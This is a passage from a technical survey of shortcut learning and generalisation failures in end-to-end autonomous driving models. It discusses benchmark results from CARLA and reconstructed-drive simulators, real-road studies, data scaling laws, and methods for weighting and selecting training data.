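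Some failures occur because the model copies a fault in its expert, rather than because it learned a shortcut or lacks a skill. In another scenario, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but left at least 2.32 metres of free road. The rule-based expert hit it in all 36 runs, and so did TransFuser v6 and BridgeDrive, which had learned from that expert's driving. Bulat and colleagues use this result to criticise Fail2Drive's solvability check, since a scene can be passable even if the expert fails. The criticism matters when designing new scenarios, but it does not undermine the existing routes, where the expert nearly always succeeded.

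Their objection to the driving score is more serious. At the blocked gaps, SimLingo averaged 52.2 points by pushing into the parked cars, while the drivers that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Fail2Drive reduces this problem by removing the blockage after a minute, so a car that waits can still finish. Any collision also counts as a failure in its success rate.

Two other studies support the idea that models often lack the right response as well as the right cue. Cercola and colleagues built pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical except that one lacked the obstacle. The planned path ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of scenes at familiar sites and 65.0% at new ones, so unfamiliar surroundings explain little of the failure. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) reports that all six models tested reacted weakly to objects in the car's path. A short round of further training on edited scenes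 made one of them, ReCogDrive, brake much harder, even for objects absent from that training. This suggests that the model could already perceive the objects but that its earlier training included few examples of hard braking for them.

### Models tested since April 2026

*BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports Fail2Drive results for five more models. The paper's own system, also called BLUE, decides at each moment whether SimLingo should generate text before choosing an action.

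| Model | Success, familiar | Success, altered | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | −17.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | −17.6% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | −29.8% |
| TransFuser v6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24.3% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21.1% |

The best scores on altered routes have risen but remain below those on familiar routes. BridgeDrive fails one in 20 familiar routes and one in four altered ones. Gains on familiar routes are also larger than gains on altered ones. TransFuser v6 leads BevAD, the model with the compressed bird's-eye view, by ten points on familiar routes and by two on altered ones.

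Adding language to driving models has not solved the problem either. Among the sensor-based models in both tables, SimLingo has the largest relative drop and BLUE the second largest. Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo on Bench2Drive with and without its generated text, and found that the text improved results on 14.5% of routes and worsened them on 23.6%. BLUE uses text more selectively, which raised success on familiar and altered routes by similar amounts and left the relative drop almost unchanged. Language pretraining was not enough to prevent these drops, but whether it reduces them is unknown because nobody has compared the same model with and without it on Fail2Drive.

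Three other projects improved existing models, either without training them on Fail2Drive's routes or without changing the driving network. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) trained SimLingo further with a form of DAgger, the expert-correction method. SimLingo's success rate on the altered routes rose from 55% to 66%. They had found that close calls were much rarer in SimLingo's training data than in its closed-loop driving, which again suggests that it lacked relevant experience.

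*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) added five safety rules that can override the commands of an unmodified TransFuser v6. One rule brakes when radar finds any kind of solid object on the planned path. The rules raised the success rate by 15% and nearly halved the loss on unfamiliar scenes. Where they prevented a failure, the car's sensors and the model's outputs had contained enough information to avoid it, but the model had not acted on that information.

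*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a more elaborate addition, which checks each planned path against a set of rules and, if the path fails, uses a general vision-language model to choose a recovery manoeuvre such as waiting, reversing or passing. The system raised success on altered routes from 75.0% to 85.3% for BridgeDrive and from 52.7% to 81.0% for another model, SparseDriveV2. SparseDriveV2 gained most, 40 points, on the routes that need unfamiliar behaviour, and remained weakest at steering around obstacles. The system also has separately trained detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles, so the gain does not come from better decisions alone.

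Checking paths without offering an alternative reduced SparseDriveV2's collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, averaged over familiar and altered routes, but its success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0%. The car could not get past the obstacles it stopped for.

### From CARLA to real roads

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They argue that a model has to be robust in CARLA before it can be robust on real roads, but even this is uncertain for models trained on real recordings, which might fail in CARLA because rendered images look unfamiliar and still handle real roadworks well. Fail2Drive shows that several leading CARLA models have learned rules that fail when one detail changes. The 22.8% drop is an average over scenarios the researchers designed to be difficult, so it does not estimate how often a car would fail on the road.

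## Evidence from real roads and reconstructed real drives

The models that failed in Fail2Drive were trained on simulated driving in CARLA. Real streets and human drivers vary far more, so models trained on real recordings might not learn the same shortcuts. This is difficult to check because nobody can replay a moment on a public road with one object removed, and companies seldom release their training data. A recall or crash investigation can establish that a system failed in a certain kind of scene, but to attribute the failure to a spurious correlation, investigators would also have to know what the training data contained or rerun the scene with the suspected cue changed.

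### Rally roads in Estonia

In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to steer a car along the narrow gravel roads of Rally Estonia. They recorded more than 500 km of human driving between May and October 2021 and trained on 460 km of it. Some networks received ordinary camera images, and others received lidar images, which show distance, the strength of the reflected laser light and the background infrared light. The networks controlled only the steering, while software held the speed at 80% of what a human had driven at the same spot.

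Each network then drove a 4.3 km stretch in both directions, and a safety driver took over when the car seemed to be in danger. The table gives the number of interventions in each drive of about 8 km, excluding those at junctions or caused by traffic.

| Test | Camera networks | Lidar networks |
|---|---|---|
| New road, conditions close to training | 2, 4, 7 | 2, 2, 3 |
| The same, with the test road in training | 3 | 0 |
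| New road at night | left the road at once | 3, 8 |
| New road in snow | left the road at once | 19, 22, 34 |

The second row tests for scene overfitting. The researchers added one recording of the test road in each direction to the training data and concluded that the lidar network clearly benefited, while the camera network gained less. But one of the networks that had never trained on that road needed two interventions on one day and none on the next, which weakens the lidar result. The camera network may have benefited slightly, since its average steering error on new spring recordings was 5.96 degrees, compared with 6.26 to 6.72 for the three that had not trained on the road. A road test with so few interventions could easily miss an effect as large as the one Poh and colleagues measured on NAVSIM.

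The failures at night and in snow are cases of distribution shift, since all the training drives took place in daylight without snow. The lidar supplies its own light, so its images changed less. In snow, the lidar networks drove fairly well in the forest but kept leaving the road between open fields. In these drives, the software also mistakenly swapped red and blue for the camera networks, although the researchers doubt that correct colours would have helped much.

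In an appendix to the study's 2022 preprint, Tampuu and colleagues compare drives with and without the mistakenly swapped colours. The three camera networks covered 665 to 744 metres per intervention with swapped colours in November, and 1,199 to 4,232 metres with correct colours in May. The lidar networks covered 2,811 to 4,233 metres per intervention with the sensor in the middle of the roof, but only 252 to 481 metres after it was moved to the front. Even cropping the image one pixel further to the left or right made the car take a different position on the road and struggle with certain turns. The drives took place in different seasons, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Still, anyone who suspects that a model is using a shortcut on a real road has to rule out a slightly misplaced sensor first.

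Open-loop error predicted driving performance better here than on nuScenes. Across 17 drives, a network's steering error on human recordings had a correlation of −0.76 with the distance it drove per intervention. The networks received no ego status to extrapolate from, and driving straight ahead soon fails on winding roads. The 17 drives also include those with swapped colours and a moved lidar, which widen the range of ability and make a high correlation easier to reach.

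### Shortcuts that developers found in their own systems

Developers can retrain a system they suspect of using a shortcut, so their reports are often more informative than an outsider's view of a crash. In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) describe the inertia problem in a real car at the British company Wayve. They trained on about 30 hours of human driving in a European city. When the network received the car's current speed, it learned to output the same speed, and the car could not start from a standstill. The problem that Codevilla and colleagues found in the CARLA simulator that year therefore also occurs in real cars.

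Hawke and colleagues still wanted the network to know how things were moving, so they gave it features computed from two successive images. To stop it from copying its past motion, they added noise $\epsilon$ to each feature $x$ in a random half of cases during training:

$$x' = x + m\,\epsilon, \qquad m \in \{0, 1\}, \quad P(m = 1) = 0.5$$

The network can use the true value when $m$ is 0, but when $m$ is 1 the value no longer reliably predicts the action, so the network has to find something else in the scene that does. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not identify which cues are causes, but it works with a large number of features, unlike de Haan and colleagues' graph search. The researchers also used it on the side cameras after finding that the network relied too heavily on spurious information in those views.

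An attempt to correct drift introduced another shortcut. To supply the missing examples of recovery, developers transform recorded images to look as if the car had been to one side, and train the network to steer back to the human's path. NVIDIA did this for PilotNet, the steering network whose design Tampuu and colleagues later adapted. The transformation assumes the world is flat, so it distorts anything that stands up from the road, and the amount of distortion indicates how far the image was shifted. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) warns that a network could learn from the distortion instead of the road. NVIDIA varied the distortion to weaken its link with the car's position.

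*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy at comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot. The policy exploited the artefacts of such simulated views, behaviour the paper calls cheating or shortcut learning. In the simulator, an undistorted image meant that the car was on the human's path, and a distorted one showed the size and direction of its error. A policy could steer well there by this rule without learning where the lane was. Images from a real camera have no such distortion, so on the road the policy steered as if the car were always on the right path and never corrected its drift.

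Few reports of a shortcut on real roads are this complete, because the developers know the cue, how it got into the training data and why it disappears in use. They introduced it themselves when they added data meant to make the car safer. To remove it, they first used unaltered video to train the part of the network that processes images, with a penalty on how much information that part passes on. Signs of distortion do not help predict a path from unaltered video, so the penalty removes them. The developers then froze that part and trained only the driving part on the simulated views.

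### Ordinary turns in rebuilt streets

Simulators built from reconstructed drives allow closed-loop tests of models trained on real data. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects 269 turns of about 90 degrees from three such simulators, HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey. A model fails a turn if it leaves the road, causes a collision, misses the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Running a red light does not count as a failure.

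The researchers tested six released models and one of their own, which they built from openpilot's lane-keeping model. Of the released models, UniAD, DrivoR and Alpamayo 1.5 appeared in earlier sections. AutoVLA is another vision-language-action model, WA-JEPA predicts how the scene will develop before it plans, and garage is related to TransFuser.

| Share of turns passed | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
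|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Retrained openpilot | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Replay of the human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The released models passed 36% of turns on average. On NAVSIM, the four with comparable results succeeded in 86% to 95% of turns, even under a stricter rule. Each NAVSIM plan starts from a position that the human driver reached, and in about half of the turns the car is already turning at that point, so the model only has to continue the turn.

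Five of the models have a simulator that their developers trained on or used for published results, and each did best on that simulator. They passed 64% of turns there and 36% on the other two simulators. Memorised streets are unlikely to explain the gap, because WA-JEPA and DrivoR never trained on HUGSIM's scenes, and at least 46 of the 57 AlpaSim turns lie outside Alpamayo's training clips. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers may have selected versions of their models by their score on the familiar simulator. Differences in camera layout could also contribute. On a simulator with a different layout, the researchers had to synthesise some models' usual views from cameras up to two metres away, and the Estonian results suggest that moving a sensor can badly harm a network's performance.

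### Small heading errors

To find out why turns fail, Gao and colleagues started the car from eight slightly different positions before each HUGSIM turn. For most models, 23% to 41% of turns succeeded from some positions and failed from others. The successful and failed drives looked alike on the approach and diverged only inside the junction, where the car's heading drifted in the failed drives.

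The researchers then changed the heading directly, rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered a junction where a model normally passed the turn. Rotating it in the more harmful direction made garage fail 3 of 17 turns, the retrained openpilot 5 of 27 and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused one failure in 176 drives. For turns that the models had failed, the researchers rotated each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2 degrees. This turned 36 of 71 failures into passes, while rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction did so for three.

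These failures fit Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's account of drift better than a shortcut. From positions on the human's drive, garage's plan strayed more than a metre from the human's path in only 2% to 3% of frames inside junctions, whether the images came from the real camera or the simulator. From positions garage had reached by itself, it did so in 12%. It had learned to plan the turn but not to correct its own small errors. Gao and colleagues do not claim to know what in the networks makes the correction too weak, and the harmful direction of rotation differed between models.

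### Turn commands that models ignore

WA-JEPA and DrivoR often failed in another way, by driving straight where they should have turned. The researchers' tests on these two models come much closer to showing a shortcut, because they changed only one input.

Swapping WA-JEPA's command from left to right at T-junctions moved the end of its planned path by less than one degree, compared with about 80 degrees for UniAD and AutoVLA. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which never required WA-JEPA to use the command. In 78% of the turns in NAVSIM's training set, the car's past motion already shows that it is turning. The images also help WA-JEPA predict the turn. With the command set to "straight", it still followed the recorded turn in 279 of 300 test scenes. In closed loop, however, no human has begun the turn when the car reaches a junction, and WA-JEPA tends to continue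 ahead if the road does. On Odyssey, it took the correct exit at 86% of junctions with only one possible exit and at 65% of those with more than one.

DrivoR responds to the command, but only at low speed. Human drivers slow down before they turn, so its training examples of turns come mostly from slow cars. On HUGSIM, it approached the junctions it missed at a median of 8.6 metres per second (31 km/h), and the command hardly affected its plan there. Gao and colleagues then gave it a false speed reading of 2 metres per second on 110 turns that it had missed. With the lower reading, it turned in 63 of them and completed 33. When they instead raised the reading by as much as they had lowered it, it completed one.

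Drivers slow down because they have decided to turn, much as the expert in the CARLA experiments on PlanT 2.0 angled the car because it had decided to overtake. DrivoR learned from human drivers on real streets, so this kind of dependence can arise without a repetitive rule-based expert. The test covers only seven junctions, too few to estimate how common the dependence is. It also offers no simple fix. When the researchers slowed the car itself, DrivoR turned just as often but completed only 13 turns, stalling halfway or swinging into the kerb on the rest.

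### A repair that came to rely on the route

Gao and colleagues then trained the openpilot model, changing only 5% of its parameters. The original model passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. Training on recorded human drives raised this to 51%, and DAgger, with a program as the expert, raised it to 76%. Removing the examples from the model's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 points on each simulator, including the two in which it had never trained.

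They then pushed the car off its line at junctions and added the recoveries to the training data. The model trained with this data recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a control trained for just as long without it. On turns without a push, it did no better than the control on any simulator, and on HUGSIM it lost 17 points.

The researchers found that the model had instead learned to steer by the route input. When they moved the route 1.75 metres sideways, the planned path moved by 38% of that distance, twice as much as in the control. Jaeger and colleagues saw a similar danger in target points. It arises here with real data because Odyssey's route can be metres off the lane at corners. Before the extra training, the model had driven 12 Odyssey turns cleanly. Afterwards it managed only two of them, but it managed 11 when the researchers supplied an accurate route.

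Next, the researchers made the route unreliable during training by shifting it up to three metres while the correct path stayed in the lane. The model no longer relied on the route more than the control did, and it kept six of the 12 turns. It also seemed to turn better on Odyssey overall, but when the researchers trained the control for just as long, most of the gain turned out to come from the additional training steps. Many of these runs used a single random seed, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement.

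### Replacing UniAD's planner

Only about a tenth of the failed turns in *LaWanle* ended in an at-fault collision with another vehicle, so the benchmark reveals little about how models respond to traffic. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested this with UniAD on 436 HUGSIM scenarios, many of which add cars to the recorded street. Look replaced only UniAD's learned planner, using sixteen hand-written ones that combine four ways of finding a path with four ways of deciding how to drive along it. These planners received the objects, forecasts and road areas that UniAD predicted, but no detailed map.

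Nine of the sixteen hand-written planners scored higher than the learned planner and seven scored lower. The best achieved a HUGSIM driving score of 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for the learned planner, although Look had tuned it on nuScenes and not on HUGSIM. Its advantage was largest when a stationary car was in the way. The learned planner hit the car in 31 of 80 such scenarios and the hand-written one in 13. Caution alone does not explain the advantage, because the gain was 14.6 points where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed and 4.0 where the hand-written one was much slower. However, HUGSIM does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which favours a planner that swerves around obstacles.

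UniAD's learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best hand-written planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. UniAD had detected enough to avoid them. TransFuser v6 had also detected enough in many of the Fail2Drive failures that simple safety rules prevented. Look does not show why UniAD's planner failed to act on the information, because it replaced the whole planner and did not vary the cues the planner received. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car, and either perception or planning could have been at fault. Giving the hand-written planner the cars' true positions would help separate the two, but Look has not yet run that test.

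## How the amount, variety and selection of recorded data change the model

Gao and colleagues improved their openpilot-based model by adding new driving data to its training set. Developers can also change a model without recording anything new by choosing how many existing recordings to use, which ones, and how much each one counts in training.

### More hours and open-loop error

In many areas of machine learning, a model's error follows a power law, so each doubling of the training data removes about the same fraction of the error. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, looked for this pattern in real driving. They trained the same end-to-end model on between 10,000 and four million recorded clips, the largest set amounting to about 30,000 hours, and measured its displacement error on other recordings. They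 fitted the curve

$$Y = 0.6833\,X^{-0.188}$$

where $X$ is the amount of training data and $Y$ is the error on a normalised scale. Each doubling multiplies the error by $2^{-0.188}$, or 0.88, so it removes about 12%.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a curve that flattens. They used a geographic split and trained on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. Their network receives a front camera image, the car's current motion and the coming manoeuvre, but no past positions. Its error at the end of a three-second plan fits

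$$y = 0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

where $x$ is the number of hours and $y$ is the error relative to that of the network trained on 16 hours. The constant, 0.543, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. At 8,192 hours the curve has already come down to 0.581, so no quantity of further recordings would remove more than about 7% of the remaining error. The researchers estimate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5% improvement about 273,000.

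Even these estimates are probably optimistic. A curve fitted to the results up to 2,048 hours predicted that the model would reach a certain error after 4,793 hours, but it took 8,192. The network was part of the reason so much data was needed. With a larger image encoder, the model reached the same error after only about 3,000 hours.

The overall curve also mostly reflects lane keeping, an easy task that makes up 91.8% of the data. Adding two side cameras hardly changed the overall error, but in a comparison at 512 hours it reduced the error on turns and lane changes by 4% to 5%.

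### Closed-loop driving as the data grows

Zheng and colleagues also let their models drive in 100 reconstructed scenes. Scores for efficiency and following the route kept rising with more data. The score for obeying traffic rules rose unsteadily, and gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. The researchers did not match these scenes to the 1,300 in their open-loop test, so part of the difference between the two tests' results may come from the choice of scenes.

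Naumann and colleagues reached a limit with much less data. They tested their models in NVIDIA's simulator on two motorway scenarios with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in lane. The average distance before the car left the drivable area increased until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre. A larger planner did not increase it, nor did altering the training images, which was meant to narrow the gap between real and simulated views.

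Naumann and colleagues partly blame drift when a car leaves a nearly empty motorway every kilometre. A lack of rare events in the training data is an unlikely cause of this failure. More hours of competent driving contain few recoveries, so the researchers recommend adding recoveries through a method such as DAgger.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, reached a more encouraging result with 447,000 hours of manual driving at Waymo. Their models receive the tracked positions of road users, a map and the state of the traffic lights instead of camera images. The researchers increased the size of the model and the dataset together, and found that the best number of parameters grows as $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of training examples as $C^{0.44}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing used for training. With ten times the computing, the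 best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

They then adapted each model to plan for the car alone and ran it in 30-second simulated drives. A drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as the amount of computing grew.

Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a poor match between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared models with different designs and training objectives. This does not explain Zheng's or Naumann's results, since each of those studies also tested one design on growing amounts of data. The Waymo models had other advantages, as they did not have to learn perception and their size increased with the amount of data. At each step, they also generated 128 possible plans and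 chose one close to the others, with an adjustment for progress. The Waymo experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the recordings alone.

Holtz and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to compare two kinds of planner, training them on five datasets with the same mix of scenarios, each about twice the size of the last. One was a point estimator, which outputs a single plan. If some experts waited at a junction and others went, the plan with the smallest average error may lie between waiting and going. The other was a diffusion planner, which starts from random noise and refines it into one of several plausible plans.

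The point estimator drove slightly better with little data, but its gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes. The diffusion planner's success rate kept rising steadily up to the largest dataset. Holtz and colleagues note that the earlier closed-loop plateaus also came from point estimators. The Waymo models, like the diffusion planner, represent several possible futures. So an early plateau may reflect how a planner represents its choices as much as any limit on what it can learn from recordings.

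### Why 100 hours of one town did not help

In Codevilla and colleagues' CARLA experiment, models trained on 100 hours of driving often performed worse than models trained on 10. All the driving took place in one small town, so the extra hours mostly repeated situations already in the data.

Holtz and colleagues also added data from towns already in the training data, but theirs helped. They built a program that can generate over a million combinations of route and scenario, and sampled 8,000 of them. The additional scenes raised BevAD's success rate on Bench2Drive from 55.3% to 72.7%. The car also learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, which it had not managed before. When extra recordings add little, the reason is evidently that they repeat the same situations, not that they come from the same towns. However, the test routes lie in the training towns, so the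 gain might be smaller in other towns.

Variety can help with situations that are missing from the data. Zheng and colleagues sorted their recordings into 23 scenario types and left two out of training: steering around an obstacle on a motorway, and waiting to turn. With 50,000 clips, the model's error on these two types was much higher than on similar types in the training data. The gap narrowed quickly as the data grew, and the model eventually did better at the motorway obstacles than on the types it had trained on. The researchers attribute this to the model combining motorway driving and low-speed swerving, which it had learned separately. The test was open-loop, so it does not show whether the car would have cleared the obstacle.

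### How pooling datasets can create a shortcut

Large datasets often pool recordings from several sources, which can create a correlation that no single source contains. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied this in robot arms, not cars. Much of the training data for such robots comes from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings that many laboratories made separately. Xing and colleagues asked three models trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, in a simulated copy of one laboratory's set-up. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task that appears only in another laboratory's recordings.

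Their argument starts with two kinds of factor. Let $u$ be something that should determine the action, such as the position of an object, and $v$ something that should not, such as the camera's viewpoint. Suppose that two datasets of equal size each contain no link between $u$ and $v$. Xing and colleagues measure the link in the pooled data by the normalised mutual information,

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

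The entropy $H$ measures how varied a factor is. It is 0 bits for a factor that never changes and 1 bit for a factor with two equally common values. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. The ratio is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

If the two datasets have no values of $u$ or $v$ in common, $v$ always reveals which dataset a recording came from, which is worth exactly one bit about $u$. Each factor's entropy is that one bit plus its average entropy within the two datasets. Substituting these values gives

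$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C_{\text{diversity}} + 4}$$

where $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, $H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$. The less varied each dataset is, the stronger the link.

Suppose, for example, that a company pools 1,000 motorway clips recorded in sunshine with 1,000 city clips recorded in rain. The expert drives at 100 km/h in half the motorway clips and 120 in the rest, and at 30 in half the city clips and 50 in the rest. The weather never varies within either set, so it cannot predict speed there, but in the pooled data rain always means 30 or 50. Speed has an entropy of one bit in each set and weather has none, so $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is 2 and the link is 4/6, or 0.67. A network could choose roughly the right speed from the brightness of the sky. It might then drive far too slowly on a wet motorway or, much worse, at 100 km/h through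 a sunny city.

If 200 of the motorway clips showed rain and 200 of the city clips showed sunshine, with speeds unchanged, weather would provide 0.28 bits of information about speed instead of one, and the link would fall to 0.19. If each set were half sunny and half rainy, the link would be zero.

For datasets that share some values, Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit:

$$\bar{I}(u,v) \le \frac{4 - C_{\text{interleave}}}{4 - C_{\text{interleave}} + C_{\text{diversity}}}$$

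$C_{\text{interleave}}$ rises from 0 when the datasets share no values to 4 when they share all of them. The limit can be loose. In the half-and-half example, it is 0.33 although the true link is zero.

The measure also exaggerates the benefit of variety that does not overlap. If the motorway clips showed either sunshine or light cloud, and the city clips either drizzle or heavy rain, $C_{\text{diversity}}$ would rise to 4. The link would fall from 0.67 to 0.5, but only because the denominator had changed, and a model could still infer the type of road from the weather every time.

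### Connecting the datasets

Xing and colleagues tested the argument in a simulator by training robot arms on two small datasets, each pairing one range of camera viewpoints with one set of object positions. They then ran the robots with the pairings swapped, so a robot that relied on the viewpoint would reach for the wrong place. Widening the range of viewpoints within each dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, made all three models rely less on the viewpoint. Both changes raised success on the swapped pairings from zero. More object positions also helped the two models that receive written instructions, but not the third, which receives only images.

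Increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten, but using each one for only one task, reduced one model's success on the swapped pairs to zero because the viewpoint now identified the task. Recording driving in ten new cities would carry the same risk if each city's recordings contained only one kind of manoeuvre.

Using a real robot arm, the researchers recorded one object from one camera position and a second object from another. They then tried two ways of connecting the datasets, one by adding a third object recorded from both positions and the other by generating artificial images of each scene from the other position.

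| Training data for the real arm | Degree of shortcut use | Success on swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate datasets | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With a third object, seen from both positions | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial views from the other position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object worked even though the researchers never recorded either original object from its missing viewpoint. A driving team might link its recordings of sunny motorways and rainy cities by also recording country roads in both sun and rain. Nobody has shown that this would be enough for driving, which involves far more variation than moving a robot arm above a table.

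Some driving datasets are divided this way. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* describes training data for TransFuser++ with 139,000 frames from six smaller CARLA towns and 198,000 from Town 12. The frames from the smaller towns cover only six older scenario types, so a network that recognizes a street from one of those towns can rule out most other types. The paper reports no test of whether the network uses this cue.

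### Why weighting by class frequency lowered the driving score

The same paper also examines how much individual frames should count in training. TransFuser++ chooses its speed from eight classes, from 0 to 20 metres per second. A target speed between two classes is split between them, so 3 metres per second counts as 25% of the 0 class and 75% of the 4 class. The original training procedure gave common classes less weight and rare ones more, a standard remedy for unbalanced data. It multiplied errors in the 0 class, which means braking or standing still, by 0.29 and errors at 16 metres per second by 4.76.

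Removing these weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85 on 400 short CARLA routes in Town 13, averaged over three training runs. The likely reason is that the 0 class mixes different situations. Most of its frames may show a car waiting at a red light, but others show the expert stopping for a pedestrian or a stop sign. If five of every 100 frames show such a crucial stop, a weight of 0.29 makes those five count as 1.45 frames, so missing a short stop adds very little to the training loss. The researchers did not confirm this by restoring the weight of the crucial stops alone.

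### Dropping frames in which nothing changes

As an alternative to class weights, the researchers filtered the frames by comparing each one with the frame before it. They kept a frame if either of two conditions held:

- The expert's target speed had changed by more than 0.1 metres per second.
- The angle to any of the path points that the network must predict had changed by more than 0.5 degrees.

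About 40% of frames passed. The researchers also kept a random 14% of the rest so that the training data would still include steady driving and waiting. This left 51% of the dataset.

In the earlier example of a 300-frame wait at a red light, the filter would keep the frame where the light turns green and about 42 of the other 299. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" would then be wrong in 2.3% of the remaining frames instead of 0.33%. The filter also separates the moment of stopping from the wait that follows, which a class weight can't do because both belong to the same speed class.

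On the CARLA competition's secret routes in Town 14, TransFuser++ scored 5.6 with filtering and 5.2 without. According to an earlier version of the paper, the two entries were in different tracks, and even identical entries could differ by more than one point. The 0.4-point difference is therefore no evidence that filtering improves driving, but the scores suggest that removing half the frames did not make it much worse. Filtering did not shorten training, because the researchers doubled the number of passes through the smaller dataset.

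### Extra weight at the moments of change

Wen and colleagues kept every frame but gave more weight to the changepoints, or "keyframes", which a copying policy gets wrong. To find them, they trained a small network $\psi$ that sees only past actions, and calculated its squared error on each frame:

$$\text{APE}_t = \big(\psi(a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \dots) - a_t\big)^2$$

The simpler version gives the frames with the largest errors a fixed high weight and all others a weight of 1. Finding those frames took less than 15 minutes even on the largest dataset.

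The table shows the percentage of successful drives in dense CARLA traffic for this method and others, with and without the car's speed as a network input. All the methods except the first use a history of images.

| Training method | With speed | Without speed |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Image history, all frames equal | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Extra weight on keyframes | 43.4% | 36.8% |
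| Expert corrections (DAgger) | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Extra weight from a general change detector | 28.7% | 20.0% |
| Extra weight on rare actions | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| Extra weight on frames the network gets wrong | 3.0% | 10.0% |

When the network received the car's speed as input, keyframe weighting only offset the performance lost by adding image history. The result was no better than with a single image, though it varied less between runs. Without the speed input, the network needed the history to estimate motion, and the weighting added 11 points.

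With speed as an input, the reweighted network drove better than the ordinary network with history, but its average error on held-out expert driving was slightly higher. It was more accurate at the keyframes and less accurate on the other frames, which make up most of the data. A developer who chose between the two networks by imitation error would therefore have picked the one that drove worse.

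### When rebalancing backfires

The last three rows of the table are all below the result for equal weights. Weighting by rarity failed here much as class weights did in TransFuser++, because a rare action is not necessarily an informative one. A long, sharp bend requires unusual steering, but after the first moment, past steering predicts the current steering well. A gentle press of the throttle is common, but it matters a great deal just after a light turns green.

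The method in the last row, called boosting, repeatedly raises the weight of the frames that the current network gets most wrong. Some of those frames may be impossible to get right, for example because the expert reacted to something outside the image. Giving them extra weight pushes the network to fit noise. Wen and colleagues mention a similar danger for their own method, though they had not seen it in their experiments. If some recorded actions are faulty, the small network will predict them badly, and those frames will look like keyframes.

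Even the right frames can get too much weight. When Wen and colleagues set that weight very high, the network learned so little from ordinary driving that the car sometimes failed to follow its lane.

### Choosing which clips to add

Companies record far more driving than they can label or train on, so they also have to select whole clips. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry to a driving challenge in the AlpaSim simulator, describes an elaborate selection process. The team drew on about 10,000 labelled clips from a collection of 300,000. It searched for clips that covered missing scenarios or known failures, matched descriptions written by a language model, or had particular features inside another driving network. After four rounds, it kept 1,400 clips.

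Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared selection methods on the same pool of clips. Their own method, MOSAIC, has three steps:

1. It divides the clips into groups, such as cities, and ranks the clips in each group by how well the current model scores on them.
2. It trains the model on small samples from each group and fits a curve to the improvement.
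3. It adds clips one at a time, always from the group with the largest expected gain.

The curve for group $i$ is

$$\Delta U_i(n) = a_i\left(1 - e^{-n/\tau_i}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of clips added, $a_i$ is the largest possible gain and $\tau_i$ determines how slowly the gain arrives. Suppose one city can add 6 points with a $\tau$ of 300, and another can add 10 points with a $\tau$ of 2,000. The first clip from the first city is worth about 0.02 points, four times as much as the first from the second city. After about 416 clips, the first city's advantage is gone and the method starts to draw on both. In the actual experiment, MOSAIC began with Boston and Singapore, moved on to Pittsburgh and left Las Vegas until last.

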